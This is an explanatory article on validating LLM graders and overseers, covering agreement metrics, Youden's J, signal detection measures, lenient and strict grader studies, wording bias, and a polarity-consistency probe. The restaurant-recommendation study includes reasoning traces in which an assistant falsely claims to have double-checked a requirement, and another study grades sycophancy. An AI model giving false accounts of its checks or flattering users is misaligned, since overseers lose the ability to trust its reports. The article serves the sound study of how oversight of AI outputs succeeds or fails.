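# Validating LLM-based graders through consistency, yes/no asymmetry and refusal behaviour

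## What does a single agreement score hide about a grader?

A grader is an AI model that gives a verdict on the output of another AI system, called the target. Most graders are large language models (LLMs), some of which also read images. The literature calls them LLM judges and the practice LLM-as-a-judge. A grader might decide whether feedback on a student's program is correct, whether a chatbot's reply breaks a safety policy, or which of two summaries is better. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, train them and label data. The usual check is to have people label a sample of the same outputs and report how often the grader agrees with them. Agreement can exceed 90% even when the grader can barely tell good outputs from bad ones.

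### What a grader receives and returns

A grader's prompt contains the task, the target's output and a criterion or rubric that describes what counts as good. It may also contain a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the common formats: a score from 1 to 10 for a single response, a choice between two responses, and a rating against a reference, which helps with factual questions the grader may be unable to answer itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds that a grader may rank a whole list, and that it can return an explanation or suggestions for improvement along with its label or score. A cut-off turns a score into a yes/no verdict, so most of what follows treats the verdict as yes or no.

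LLM graders are attractive because they cost less than human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) named scalability and explainability as their two benefits, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) credits that work with showing that strong graders agree with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. The AI developer Anthropic advises in its documentation that many automatically graded questions with a slightly weaker signal are better than a few graded by hand. Its engineering blog describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to LLM graders with periodic human calibration. Using more questions works well when a grader's errors are random, because they average out, but if the errors always lean the same way, a larger test only makes the wrong score look more precise.

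### Four kinds of verdict

Take 1,000 outputs, of which people have labelled 925 valid and 75 invalid. A lenient grader accepts 96% of the valid outputs and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. These are round figures from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, who measured LLM graders on programming feedback. Rounded to whole outputs, the verdicts fall out like this:

| | Valid according to people | Invalid according to people |
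|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 888 (true positives) | 56 (false positives) |
| Grader rejects | 37 (false negatives) | 19 (true negatives) |

Outputs that truly meet the criterion are positive cases, and the rest are negative cases. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the grader accepts, here 888 of 925, or 96%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative cases that it rejects, here 19 of 75, or 25%. Medical statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence is the share of positive cases among graded outputs, here 92.5%. Accuracy, which many papers report as "agreement" or "exact match", is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 907 (888 + 19) of 1,000, or 90.7%.

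A one-line program that prints "yes" without reading anything would get all 925 valid outputs right and all 75 invalid ones wrong. Its accuracy would be 92.5%, almost two points higher than that of the lenient language model grader.

The 90.7% agreement score also hides that about two in three of the lenient grader's rejections are mistakes. Of the 56 outputs it rejects, only 19 are invalid. The overall pass rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because the grader reports 94.4% for the target, close to the true 92.5%. The two rates are close because of the mix of cases and because wrongful rejections partly offset wrongful acceptances.

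A grader with a lower agreement score can be much better. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports all four outcomes for its grader: 61.2% true positives, 0.9% false positives, 10.8% false negatives and 27.1% true negatives. Its agreement is 88.3%, lower than the lenient grader's, but these figures give a TPR of 85% and a TNR of almost 97%. Most of its errors come from being too strict, such as marking a correct but underspecified answer as incorrect.

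Most papers disclose less. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a grader decided whether a reported software flaw matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the grader's decisions, and it agreed with them on 48, for a headline figure of 96%. Both disagreements were true matches that the grader had rejected, so its true positive rate depends on how many true matches the sample held. The rate would be 80% with 10 true matches and 95% with 40. The researchers also rechecked every finding that the grader had accepted in the full evaluation, which most teams don't do, and found one false acceptance. This recheck did not cover wrongful rejections outside the sample.

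Graders can err in different directions on the same material. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared several graders that were meant to flag violations. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. A safety team would want to know which error its grader tends to make, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) fairly criticises research on agreement for measuring whether a grader ranks like a human but seldom measuring what it misses.

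### Correcting for chance with kappa

The standard repair is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random while keeping its own overall rate of "yes". The lenient grader says yes to 94.4% of outputs and people say yes to 92.5%, so p_e is 0.944 × 0.925 + 0.056 × 0.075, or about 0.878. Kappa is then (0.907 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.24. For the program that always prints "yes", expected agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is exactly zero. Kappa therefore correctly ranks the lenient grader above this program, while accuracy ranked it below.

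*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons with expert human judgments. Every grader's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. A grader with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of roughly one third, since a verdict can be A, B or tie. But chance agreement of one third would only lower 0.85 to 0.78, so it can't explain the whole gap. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably accounts for much of the rest. The recommendation to report kappa beside raw agreement still holds.

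Kappa also changes with prevalence, even when the raters behave no differently. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Of those agreements, 52 were "yes" and 1 was "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then rebalances the data to 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" verdicts, which keeps the total at 53 agreements but raises kappa to 0.77.

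Some statisticians would therefore drop kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report that three raters agreed 84% of the time on one feature of 57 clinical trials, yet their kappa was 0.04. They recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which gave 0.88 on the same ratings. AC1 may be reasonable for checking how reproducible a set of ratings is, but it is a poor choice for validating a grader. It brings back the original fault, because in the example above it gives about 0.89 to the lenient grader and about 0.92 to the program that always prints "yes".

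### Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that the right summary is an older and simpler one, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

J runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when a grader is equally likely to say "yes" to good and bad outputs, and negative when it says "yes" more often to bad outputs than to good ones. The lenient grader has a J of 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, and the program that always prints "yes" has a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, equals (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same information on a more familiar scale. It is 60.5% for the lenient grader and 50% for the program.

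Prevalence does not affect either rate because each is calculated from only one kind of case. Adding more valid outputs to the sample improves the estimate of the TPR but does not systematically raise or lower it. The table below keeps the lenient grader's two rates fixed and changes only the mix of outputs.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
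| 10% | 32.1% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Kappa equals J at a prevalence of 50%. At any other prevalence, it is J multiplied by a factor that depends on prevalence and on how often the grader answers yes. Accuracy is also less misleading in pairwise grading, because prevalence is 50% if the better response is equally likely to be in either position.

A further reason to prefer J concerns what people mostly use graders for, which is comparing targets. Suppose a share x of a target's outputs is truly valid. The grader accepts valid outputs at the rate TPR and invalid ones at the rate 1 − TNR, so the pass rate that it reports is

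y = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

Write the same equation for a second target, subtract, and the constant terms cancel. The reported difference equals (TPR + TNR − 1) times the true difference, which is J times the true difference. If one target is valid 90% of the time and another 80%, the lenient grader reports 93.9% and 91.8%. Ten points have shrunk to 2.1. With 1,000 outputs from each target, a perfect grader would place them more than six standard errors apart, whereas the lenient grader leaves a gap of about 1.8 standard errors, which many analysts would dismiss as noise. (Anyone who knows the two rates can also solve the equation for x and so correct the score, under conditions that need checking.)

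Collot and colleagues tested the argument by simulation. In each of 100,000 rounds they drew three graders and five targets at random, picked a grader by one metric, and checked whether that grader ranked the targets best. It did in 75.2% of rounds when they picked by balanced accuracy, 67.5% with accuracy, and 61.7% with F1, a popular score that ignores true negatives. The algebra does not depend on the simulation, but the exact margins deserve some caution. The main text and the appendix give different sample sizes for these figures, and the simulation drew each grader's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated graders were worse than a coin flip, which real candidates rarely are.

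### Where J falls short

J depends on a grader's prompt and cut-off as well as on the model. If a grader scores from 1 to 10 and the passing mark moves from 5 to 8, TPR falls, TNR rises, and J changes although the model has not. Changing the prompt's wording can have the same effect as moving the cut-off. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded suggestions for improving user interfaces and accepted 43% of the bad ones. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised kappa against the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. If a grader returns scores, analysts can avoid the cut-off by computing the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) recommends this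 measure for early stages of development, when nobody needs a cut-off yet.

J also gives both error rates equal weight, so individual errors count equally only when prevalence is 50%. Smits shows that maximising J amounts to assigning a weight to each kind of mistake, and that these weights depend on prevalence. In the worked example of 1,000 outputs, wrongly accepting one invalid output lowers J as much as wrongly rejecting about twelve valid ones.

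In an example from Collot and colleagues, accuracy and J favour different graders. Two graders looked for policy violations among 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Grader A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Grader B missed 36 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The paper calls A the correct choice, which follows if the purpose is to compare violation rates between targets. If the purpose is to block individual responses, A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better filter only if a missed violation is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. J weights a missed violation about eleven times as heavily as a false alarm here, and a team that disagrees with that ratio should use its own. Any report that gives J should therefore also give the two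 underlying rates.

J does not depend on prevalence as long as the difficulty of the cases within each class stays the same, but in medicine it often changes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests mostly err on people near the diagnostic boundary, so sensitivity and specificity shift with the share of borderline patients. In its simulations of a disease with 20% prevalence, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when many people were near the boundary, and 98% and 99% when few were. A grader checked only on obvious failures and flawless answers will likewise look better than it is. Comparing two targets also requires the grader's error rates to be the same for both, which they won't be if the grader favours outputs from its own model family.

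Finally, J can be no more precise than the rate for the rarer class. With 75 invalid outputs, a measured TNR of 25% is compatible with a true value from roughly 17% to 36%, however many valid outputs the sample contains.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

Researchers report a grader's agreement with people and also its agreement with itself when given the same prompt again. Measurement theory, a social science framework that Chehbouni and colleagues apply to graders, distinguishes the two. Reliability, or consistency, concerns random error, which makes repeated measurements scatter. Validity concerns systematic error, which makes measurements miss what they are meant to measure. The program that always prints "yes", for example, has perfect consistency but a J of zero.

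A real grader can be highly consistent and still judge poorly. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. But in pairwise comparisons it favoured one position by 19 percentage points over an even split, whatever the responses said. Its kappa was 0.29 on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. Repeating the questions would not have exposed the position bias, because the model repeated the bias too.

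Agreement between different graders doesn't show that they agree with humans either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM graders and three human annotators score legal reasoning about cases of the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the LLM graders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41 (alpha is a measure like kappa that handles several raters; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But each LLM grader's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the LLM graders share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

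However, the three humans reached an alpha of only 0.09 among themselves. An average of three scores that hardly agree is mostly noise, so even an ideal grader's scores could not correlate strongly with it. The result supports the warning against taking agreement between graders as proof of validity, but it cannot show whether the graders or the annotators judged comprehensiveness better.

### When the labels are wrong

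Every figure above rests on the assumption that the human label is correct, which is more justified for some tasks than others. In *Beyond Case Law*, two raters who had an official answer to compare with reached a kappa of 0.88. For looser criteria such as fluency, people often lack a shared definition. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how studies of graders use SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries. They found that one study asked the grader which summary was more fluent without defining fluency, while another used its own definition. The rating scales they found included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, although the human annotators had used 1 to 5. When the grader's instructions differ from the annotators' in these ways, the correlation between their scores doesn't measure agreement on the same question.

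Some researchers measure a grader against human agreement, which is a lower target than perfect agreement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* takes human agreement of 0.724 as the ceiling and reports that its grader, at 0.48, reaches 67% of it. This comparison helps show how difficult the task is, but the grader's kappa is still only moderate. Human agreement is also not a strict ceiling, because a grader can match the majority of several annotators more often than the annotators match one another.

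Small labelling errors distort a grader's measured performance on a class most when that class is rare. Suppose a perfect grader judges the 1,000 outputs of the worked example, and the human labels are wrong at random 2% of the time. About 18 valid outputs are then labelled "invalid", along with about 74 that really are invalid. The grader correctly accepts those 18, but the comparison counts them as errors, so its measured TNR drops to 80%. It is worth having a second person review the outputs that the grader accepted and the first person rejected before concluding that the grader lets bad outputs through.

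## Is the grader biased toward one answer, or unable to tell good from bad?

A grader that accepts three quarters of invalid outputs may be almost unable to tell them from valid ones, or it may tell them apart fairly well but set a very low bar for acceptance. A developer can easily fix a low bar by raising the pass mark or rewording the prompt. Poor discrimination usually calls for a better model or better information, such as a reference answer. Youden's J can't separate these two faults because it changes with both the bar and the grader's ability. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the bar and the ability.

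### Discrimination and threshold

The theory assumes that every output gives the grader some amount of evidence that the output is good, and that the grader accepts the output when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Valid outputs give more evidence on average, but the amounts for valid and invalid outputs overlap, so at any threshold the grader accepts some invalid outputs and rejects some valid ones.

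Let H be the rate at which the grader accepts positive cases, which is the TPR, and F the rate at which it accepts negative cases, which is 1 − TNR. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from a model in which the evidence from negative cases forms a bell curve centred on 0 and the evidence from positive cases forms one centred on d', both with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is at t, then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d', the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. This distance measures the grader's discrimination, and it is 0 for a grader that can't tell the groups apart. The formula for c gives t − d'/2, the position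 of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, which measures response bias. A negative c means that the grader is lenient, and a positive c means that it is strict.

Papers differ in which verdict they count as the signal, which flips the sign of c but doesn't change d'. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models know when to act, counts "yes, act" as the signal, so a positive c means reluctance to act. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the rejection of flawed work, so a negative c means readiness to reject. Every c below uses acceptance as the signal, so the signs from *Beyond Accuracy* are reversed.

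A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate.

### Two graders with the same discrimination

The lenient grader in the earlier worked example has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, so H is 0.96 and F is 0.75. Its d' is 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.08, and its c is about −1.21. Jain and colleagues measured a TPR of 83.8% and a TNR of 53.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task. Its d' is 0.99 − (−0.09), or about 1.07, and its c is about −0.45.

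The two graders therefore discriminate equally well and differ only in their threshold for accepting an output. If the lenient grader's threshold were raised until it accepted only 83.8% of valid outputs, then under the model it would reject about 54% of invalid ones, almost exactly the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But J is higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.37 versus 0.21), while accuracy is higher for the lenient grader (90.7% versus 81.5%) if 92.5% of outputs are valid.

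J is still the right measure for comparing targets when a team must use each grader exactly as configured. A team that can change the prompt or the pass mark should look at d' first, because the threshold is the part it can adjust. The lenient grader has both faults. It accepts too readily, and it would still be mediocre with a perfectly placed threshold, because with a d' of 1.08, J peaks at 0.41, where the grader gets about 70% of each kind of case right.

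Two things weaken the comparison. The 96% and 25% are round numbers that describe most of the graders in the study, not one model's measured rates. And d', like J, is only as precise as the rate for the rarer class. With 925 valid and 75 invalid outputs, the 95% margin of error on the lenient grader's d' is about ±0.34.

### When the two groups are not equally spread

The calculation also assumes that the evidence from valid outputs varies as much as the evidence from invalid ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this equal-variance assumption on three small open models answering factual questions. The evidence was the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and Cacioli measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The study used 168,000 trials over two question sets and seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's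 output is.

If the variances are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) at a series of thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which means that the evidence from correct answers was more spread out. For the two models trained to follow instructions, it was mostly around 0.6. A measure called d_a allows for a slope s other than 1:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s · z(H) − z(F))

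With a slope of 0.6, d_a is 0.46 for the lenient grader and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much better at telling valid from invalid outputs. If the invalid outputs were the more variable group, with a slope of 1/0.6, the lenient grader would do better, with a d_a of 1.63 against 1.26. The two graders are equal only if the slope is close to 1. Cacioli's models were answering questions, not grading, so 0.6 is not an estimate for graders, but the result is a good reason not to assume equal variance.

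Estimating the slope requires more than one pair of rates. A developer can get more pairs by having the grader return a score, say from 1 to 10, and calculating H and F at each possible pass mark. The same data give the area under the ROC curve, which can be calculated without assuming bell curves. In Cacioli's study, a higher temperature shifted the threshold but also changed how well the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so changing the temperature is not equivalent to moving the pass mark.

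### Fourteen graders of programming feedback

Jain and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of lenient grading. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then graded all the feedback line by line as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours. The six sets contain 5,520 valid items and 453 invalid ones (about 7.5% of the total). Most of the invalid items were wrong suggestions, and the rest referred to code that was not in the student's program.

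Most of the 14 graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (the highest TNR) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (the lowest TPR). The paper presents it as a strong model that struggles as a grader. In signal detection terms, it tells valid from invalid feedback about as well as a typical grader but is much less lenient.

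The researchers call this pattern agreeableness bias, and it usually made the evaluated models look better than they were. But the largest error by any single grader was an underestimate. People judged 92.8% of the feedback from the model Qwen Coder Plus to be valid, while the graders' estimates ranged from 75.2%, which is 17.6 points too low, to 97.6%. When so few items are invalid, a grader that wrongly rejects a modest share of the valid ones can distort the pass rate more than one that accepts almost everything.

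A low threshold for accepting feedback does not explain all the missed errors. Even after the researchers repaired some badly formatted verdicts, all 14 graders missed the same 26% or 29% of the invalid items (the paper gives both figures). If each grader rejected 25% of invalid items independently of the others, all 14 would miss less than 2% of them. Evidently none of the models can distinguish some invalid feedback from valid feedback, so a stricter threshold would catch it only by also rejecting a lot of valid feedback. For the same reason, the voting schemes that Jain and colleagues tried could correct only part of the bias.

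The prompt may also have made the grader more likely to accept feedback. It included the student's program, the test results and a corrected program, and the grader had to list the mistakes before classifying each line of feedback. But the target had written both the corrected program and the feedback. If it misidentified the student's mistake, the same error could appear in both and make the feedback look consistent. The prompt also included a worked example with a line of feedback labelled valid, and examples can influence verdicts.

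The measured rates are somewhat uncertain because some verdicts were missing. At first 9.7% were missing, mostly because the grader's output did not match the required format. Matching near-identical text reduced this to 3.5%. If verdicts were missing more often for difficult feedback, the rates for the remaining items look better than they should.

### Graders that are too strict

The grader in *Beyond Case Law*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, errs in the opposite direction. It compared answers about Korean fire-safety law with the official answers from the National Fire Agency. Its TPR of 85% and TNR of almost 97% give a d' of about 2.89 and a c of about +0.41, so it discriminates well but leans toward rejection. With a neutral threshold, it would grade about 93% of correct and incorrect answers alike accurately.

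The prompt helps explain why the grader is strict. It allowed a 1 only if the answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the official answer, and a 0 otherwise. The grader tended to reject correct answers that gave more specific detail than a short official answer. The validation used human-labelled answers from GPT-4o, the same model as the grader, so the grader was strict even toward its own model's output. The few false acceptances included generic answers that omitted a specific detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

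Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. The grader assesses whether the user's claim is valid and classifies the response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules then turn these two judgments into a verdict. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, and the grader compared with their majority like this:

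| | Inappropriate agreement according to people | No inappropriate agreement according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says "yes, inappropriate agreement" | 131 | 24 |
| Grader says "no" | 0 | 144 |

The grader caught every case of sycophancy but also flagged 24 of the 168 responses that had none. It said "yes" too often, but "yes" here means it found a fault, so the grader is strict. Someone who counted only the "yes" answers would have wrongly concluded that it was agreeable. If the criterion is instead that a response should be free of inappropriate agreement, the TPR is 144 of 168, or 86%, and the TNR is 100%.

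The four sets of rates compare like this, with the log-linear correction applied to the sycophancy grader's d' and c:

| Grader | TPR | TNR | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader (typical of Jain and colleagues) | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety law | 85% | 97% | 0.82 | 2.89 | +0.41 |
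| Sycophancy grader | 86% | 100% | 0.86 | 3.73 | +0.81 |

The d' of 3.73 is fragile because the grader missed no cases at all. One miss would have lowered it to about 3.3.

The value of c also depends on how readily people flag a response. After discussing their disagreements, the three annotators flagged 46%, 37% and 43% of the responses, while the grader flagged 52%. The grader would look less strict if the first annotator had supplied all the labels and more strict if the second had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the grader erred more often where the annotators remained split (6 of 28 cases, or 21%) than where they were unanimous (18 of 269, or 7%). But the unanimous cases still account for most of its 24 errors, so ambiguous cases explain only a minority of the false alarms.

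### A preference for the word "no"

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine legal-text tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five wordings. The neutral one offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a clause. The others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether the model didn't agree ("don't you agree"), and whether the model disagreed.

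Braun found no acquiescence (a tendency to agree) and concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Changing the neutral English question to a plain yes/no question increased answers equivalent to the second option in every model, by 31% to 203%. In every model except Llama 3.3 70B, asking "do you disagree" produced more "no" answers than the neutral question had produced choices of the second option. In German and Polish the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

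The published counts support only part of this conclusion. Answering "no" to "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means calling the clause valid, which is the first option in the neutral wording, but Braun compares these answers with choices of the second option. A fairer check is to add up the "no" answers to the two opposite questions. A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one of them for each text, so the total should equal the number of English texts, 3,394.

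| Model | "No" to "do you agree" | "No" to "do you disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

A consistent model would answer "no" 3,394 times. Only GPT-4o exceeded that, by a small margin, and the other four models fell short of it. Compared with the neutral wording, every direct question moved all five models' verdicts toward the second option, whether that meant answering "no" or "yes". The models may have been stricter when asked to confirm a label, but the neutral wording always listed the first option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first would produce the same shift. Braun tested one prompt per wording, used only legal texts, and had the models classify passages rather than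 grade another model's output.

If researchers ask only one question, a preference for the word "no" can look like a strict threshold. Dong and colleagues separated the two by asking 16 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, and also whether it was a mistake. A preference for "no" lowers approval of the tool on the first question and raises it on the second, while a strict threshold lowers approval on both. Four models had a strong preference for "no" and a nearly neutral threshold. The other 12 were still reluctant to approve the tool after the researchers removed the effect of word preference. These models were not grading outputs, but the results show that both kinds of bias exist and that a grader's measured threshold, c, may combine them.

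### How a reasoning trace changes the verdict

Targets increasingly return an account of the steps they claim to have taken along with their answer. A thorough account could persuade a grader to accept bad work. Chen and colleagues tested this with five models acting as overseers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B.

The study used 19 restaurant recommendations. In each task, a user listed several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, some excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and one of the excerpts always revealed the error. The researchers kept all this fixed and varied the trace between four levels:

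- no trace,
- a four-step summary,
- a detailed walk through each requirement,
- the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

They also varied whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. They ran each combination three times, which produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

The traces did not make the overseers gullible. They made them reject more correct recommendations. Without labels on the reviews, the pooled results were:

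| Trace | Accuracy | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed with claimed re-check | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The overseers missed almost no errors, and the whole loss in accuracy came from rejecting good work. Someone looking only at accuracy, or only at J, which falls from 0.60 to 0.40, would wrongly conclude that the overseers had become worse at spotting errors. Chen and colleagues estimate that a detailed trace is worth including only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

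The size of the effect depended heavily on the overseer. Wrongful rejections rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one for Qwen3-Next 80B, but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Next 80B's reported confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so filtering by confidence would not have removed its mistakes.

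Some of this strictness was reasonable. Without labels on the reviews, an overseer could not tell which restaurant a bad review described, and about 60% of the stated reasons for wrongful rejections mentioned this problem. Adding labels eliminated that reason and reduced wrongful rejections considerably, from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B with the most elaborate trace. Even with labels, wrongful rejections rose with trace length for the three overseers other than the Claude models, from 5% to 30% for Gemma. The overseers often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that the restaurant met one of the requirements.

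Chen and colleagues' experiment clearly shows which kind of error increased, but it doesn't establish that discrimination stayed the same. They attribute the entire fall in accuracy to a shift in the threshold, since the pooled d' hardly changed. However, the reported figures for Qwen3-Next 80B imply that its own d' fell from about 2.2 to below 1. Even that fall may not be real, because the model apparently rejected every flawed recommendation in both conditions. When the measured rate is 100%, the log-linear correction and the number of cases determine z, and the true d' could be much higher. Establishing that discrimination stayed the same would require errors that overseers sometimes miss, and Chen and colleagues name hidden errors as the next test.

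### What determines the direction

An independent reference answer probably helps a grader tell good answers from bad, but it does not by itself determine how strict the grader is. The fire-safety grader had official answers and was strict, while the graders of programming feedback had only the target's own correction and were lenient. But the sycophancy grader and the overseers of restaurant recommendations were strict without official answers.

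The choice of model does not explain everything either. GPT-4o was one of the 14 graders of programming feedback, none of which had a TNR above 53.5%, yet it reached almost 97% on fire-safety law. The model still matters, because different models leaned differently on identical material in both the programming and the restaurant studies. Dong and colleagues found that even two releases of Mistral Small 24B differed, with one reluctant to approve an action and the other too ready to approve it.

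The studies also differ in their prompts. The restaurant overseers were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims before deciding. The fire-safety grader had to require answers to be complete as well as correct, while the programming graders only had to decide whether each line of feedback addressed a mistake. The share of acceptable outputs also varied, from about 92% for programming feedback to 72% for fire-safety answers and 56% for the sycophancy test. This share does not enter the formula for c, but bad outputs may be of a different kind, perhaps subtler, in tests where they are rare.

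Values of c can be compared between studies only to a limited extent. Dong and colleagues explain that the zero point of c lies midway between a test's good and bad cases, so it depends on that test's mix of examples. In their data, a model's threshold on one test did not consistently predict its threshold on others. The difference between −1.21 for programming feedback and +0.41 for fire-safety law is therefore weak evidence of how strict either grader would be on other tests.

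None of these studies gave the same grader the same outputs with and without an independent reference answer. That experiment would be easy to run, and repeating it with several models and with both lenient and strict instructions would show how much each factor contributes. Until then, developers need to measure a new grader's TPR and TNR on the task itself, because they can't predict which way it will lean from the model's name or the presence of a reference.

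## Does the verdict reverse when the question is reversed?

A grader that judges an output correct should answer "yes" to "Is this correct?" and "no" to "Is this incorrect?". A polarity probe tests whether a grader's answers to both questions about the same output are consistent. Braun used opposite survey-style questions in a similar way. The probe needs no human labels, and it helps distinguish a high threshold for correctness from a tendency to say "no".

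### The four outcomes

The developer sends each output to the grader twice, in separate calls, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The two prompts differ only in the question. Each output then falls into one of four groups, as in this invented example with 200 outputs:

| Invented numbers | "No" to "Is this incorrect?" | "Yes" to "Is this incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "Is this correct?" | 104 (consistent acceptance) | 8 (yes to both) |
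| "No" to "Is this correct?" | 42 (no to both) | 46 (consistent rejection) |

The grader contradicts itself on 50 of the 200 outputs, answering "yes" to both questions on 8 and "no" to both on 42. Random errors, equally likely on either question, would make these counts about equal, so the grader is biased toward "no". The difference is (8 − 42)/200, or −17 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points.

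Adding the two shares of "yes" answers and subtracting 100%, the total for a consistent grader, gives the same gap. The grader answers "yes" to "Is this correct?" for 112 outputs (56%) and to "Is this incorrect?" for 54 (27%), so the gap is 56 + 27 − 100 = −17 percentage points.

The gap also affects the target's score. The pass rate is 56% under the first question and 73% under the second, where the grader marks 146 of the 200 outputs as not incorrect. Averaging the two rates gives 64.5% and cancels out the preference for "no" if that preference is equally strong under both questions, but checking whether 64.5% is close to the true pass rate requires labelled outputs.

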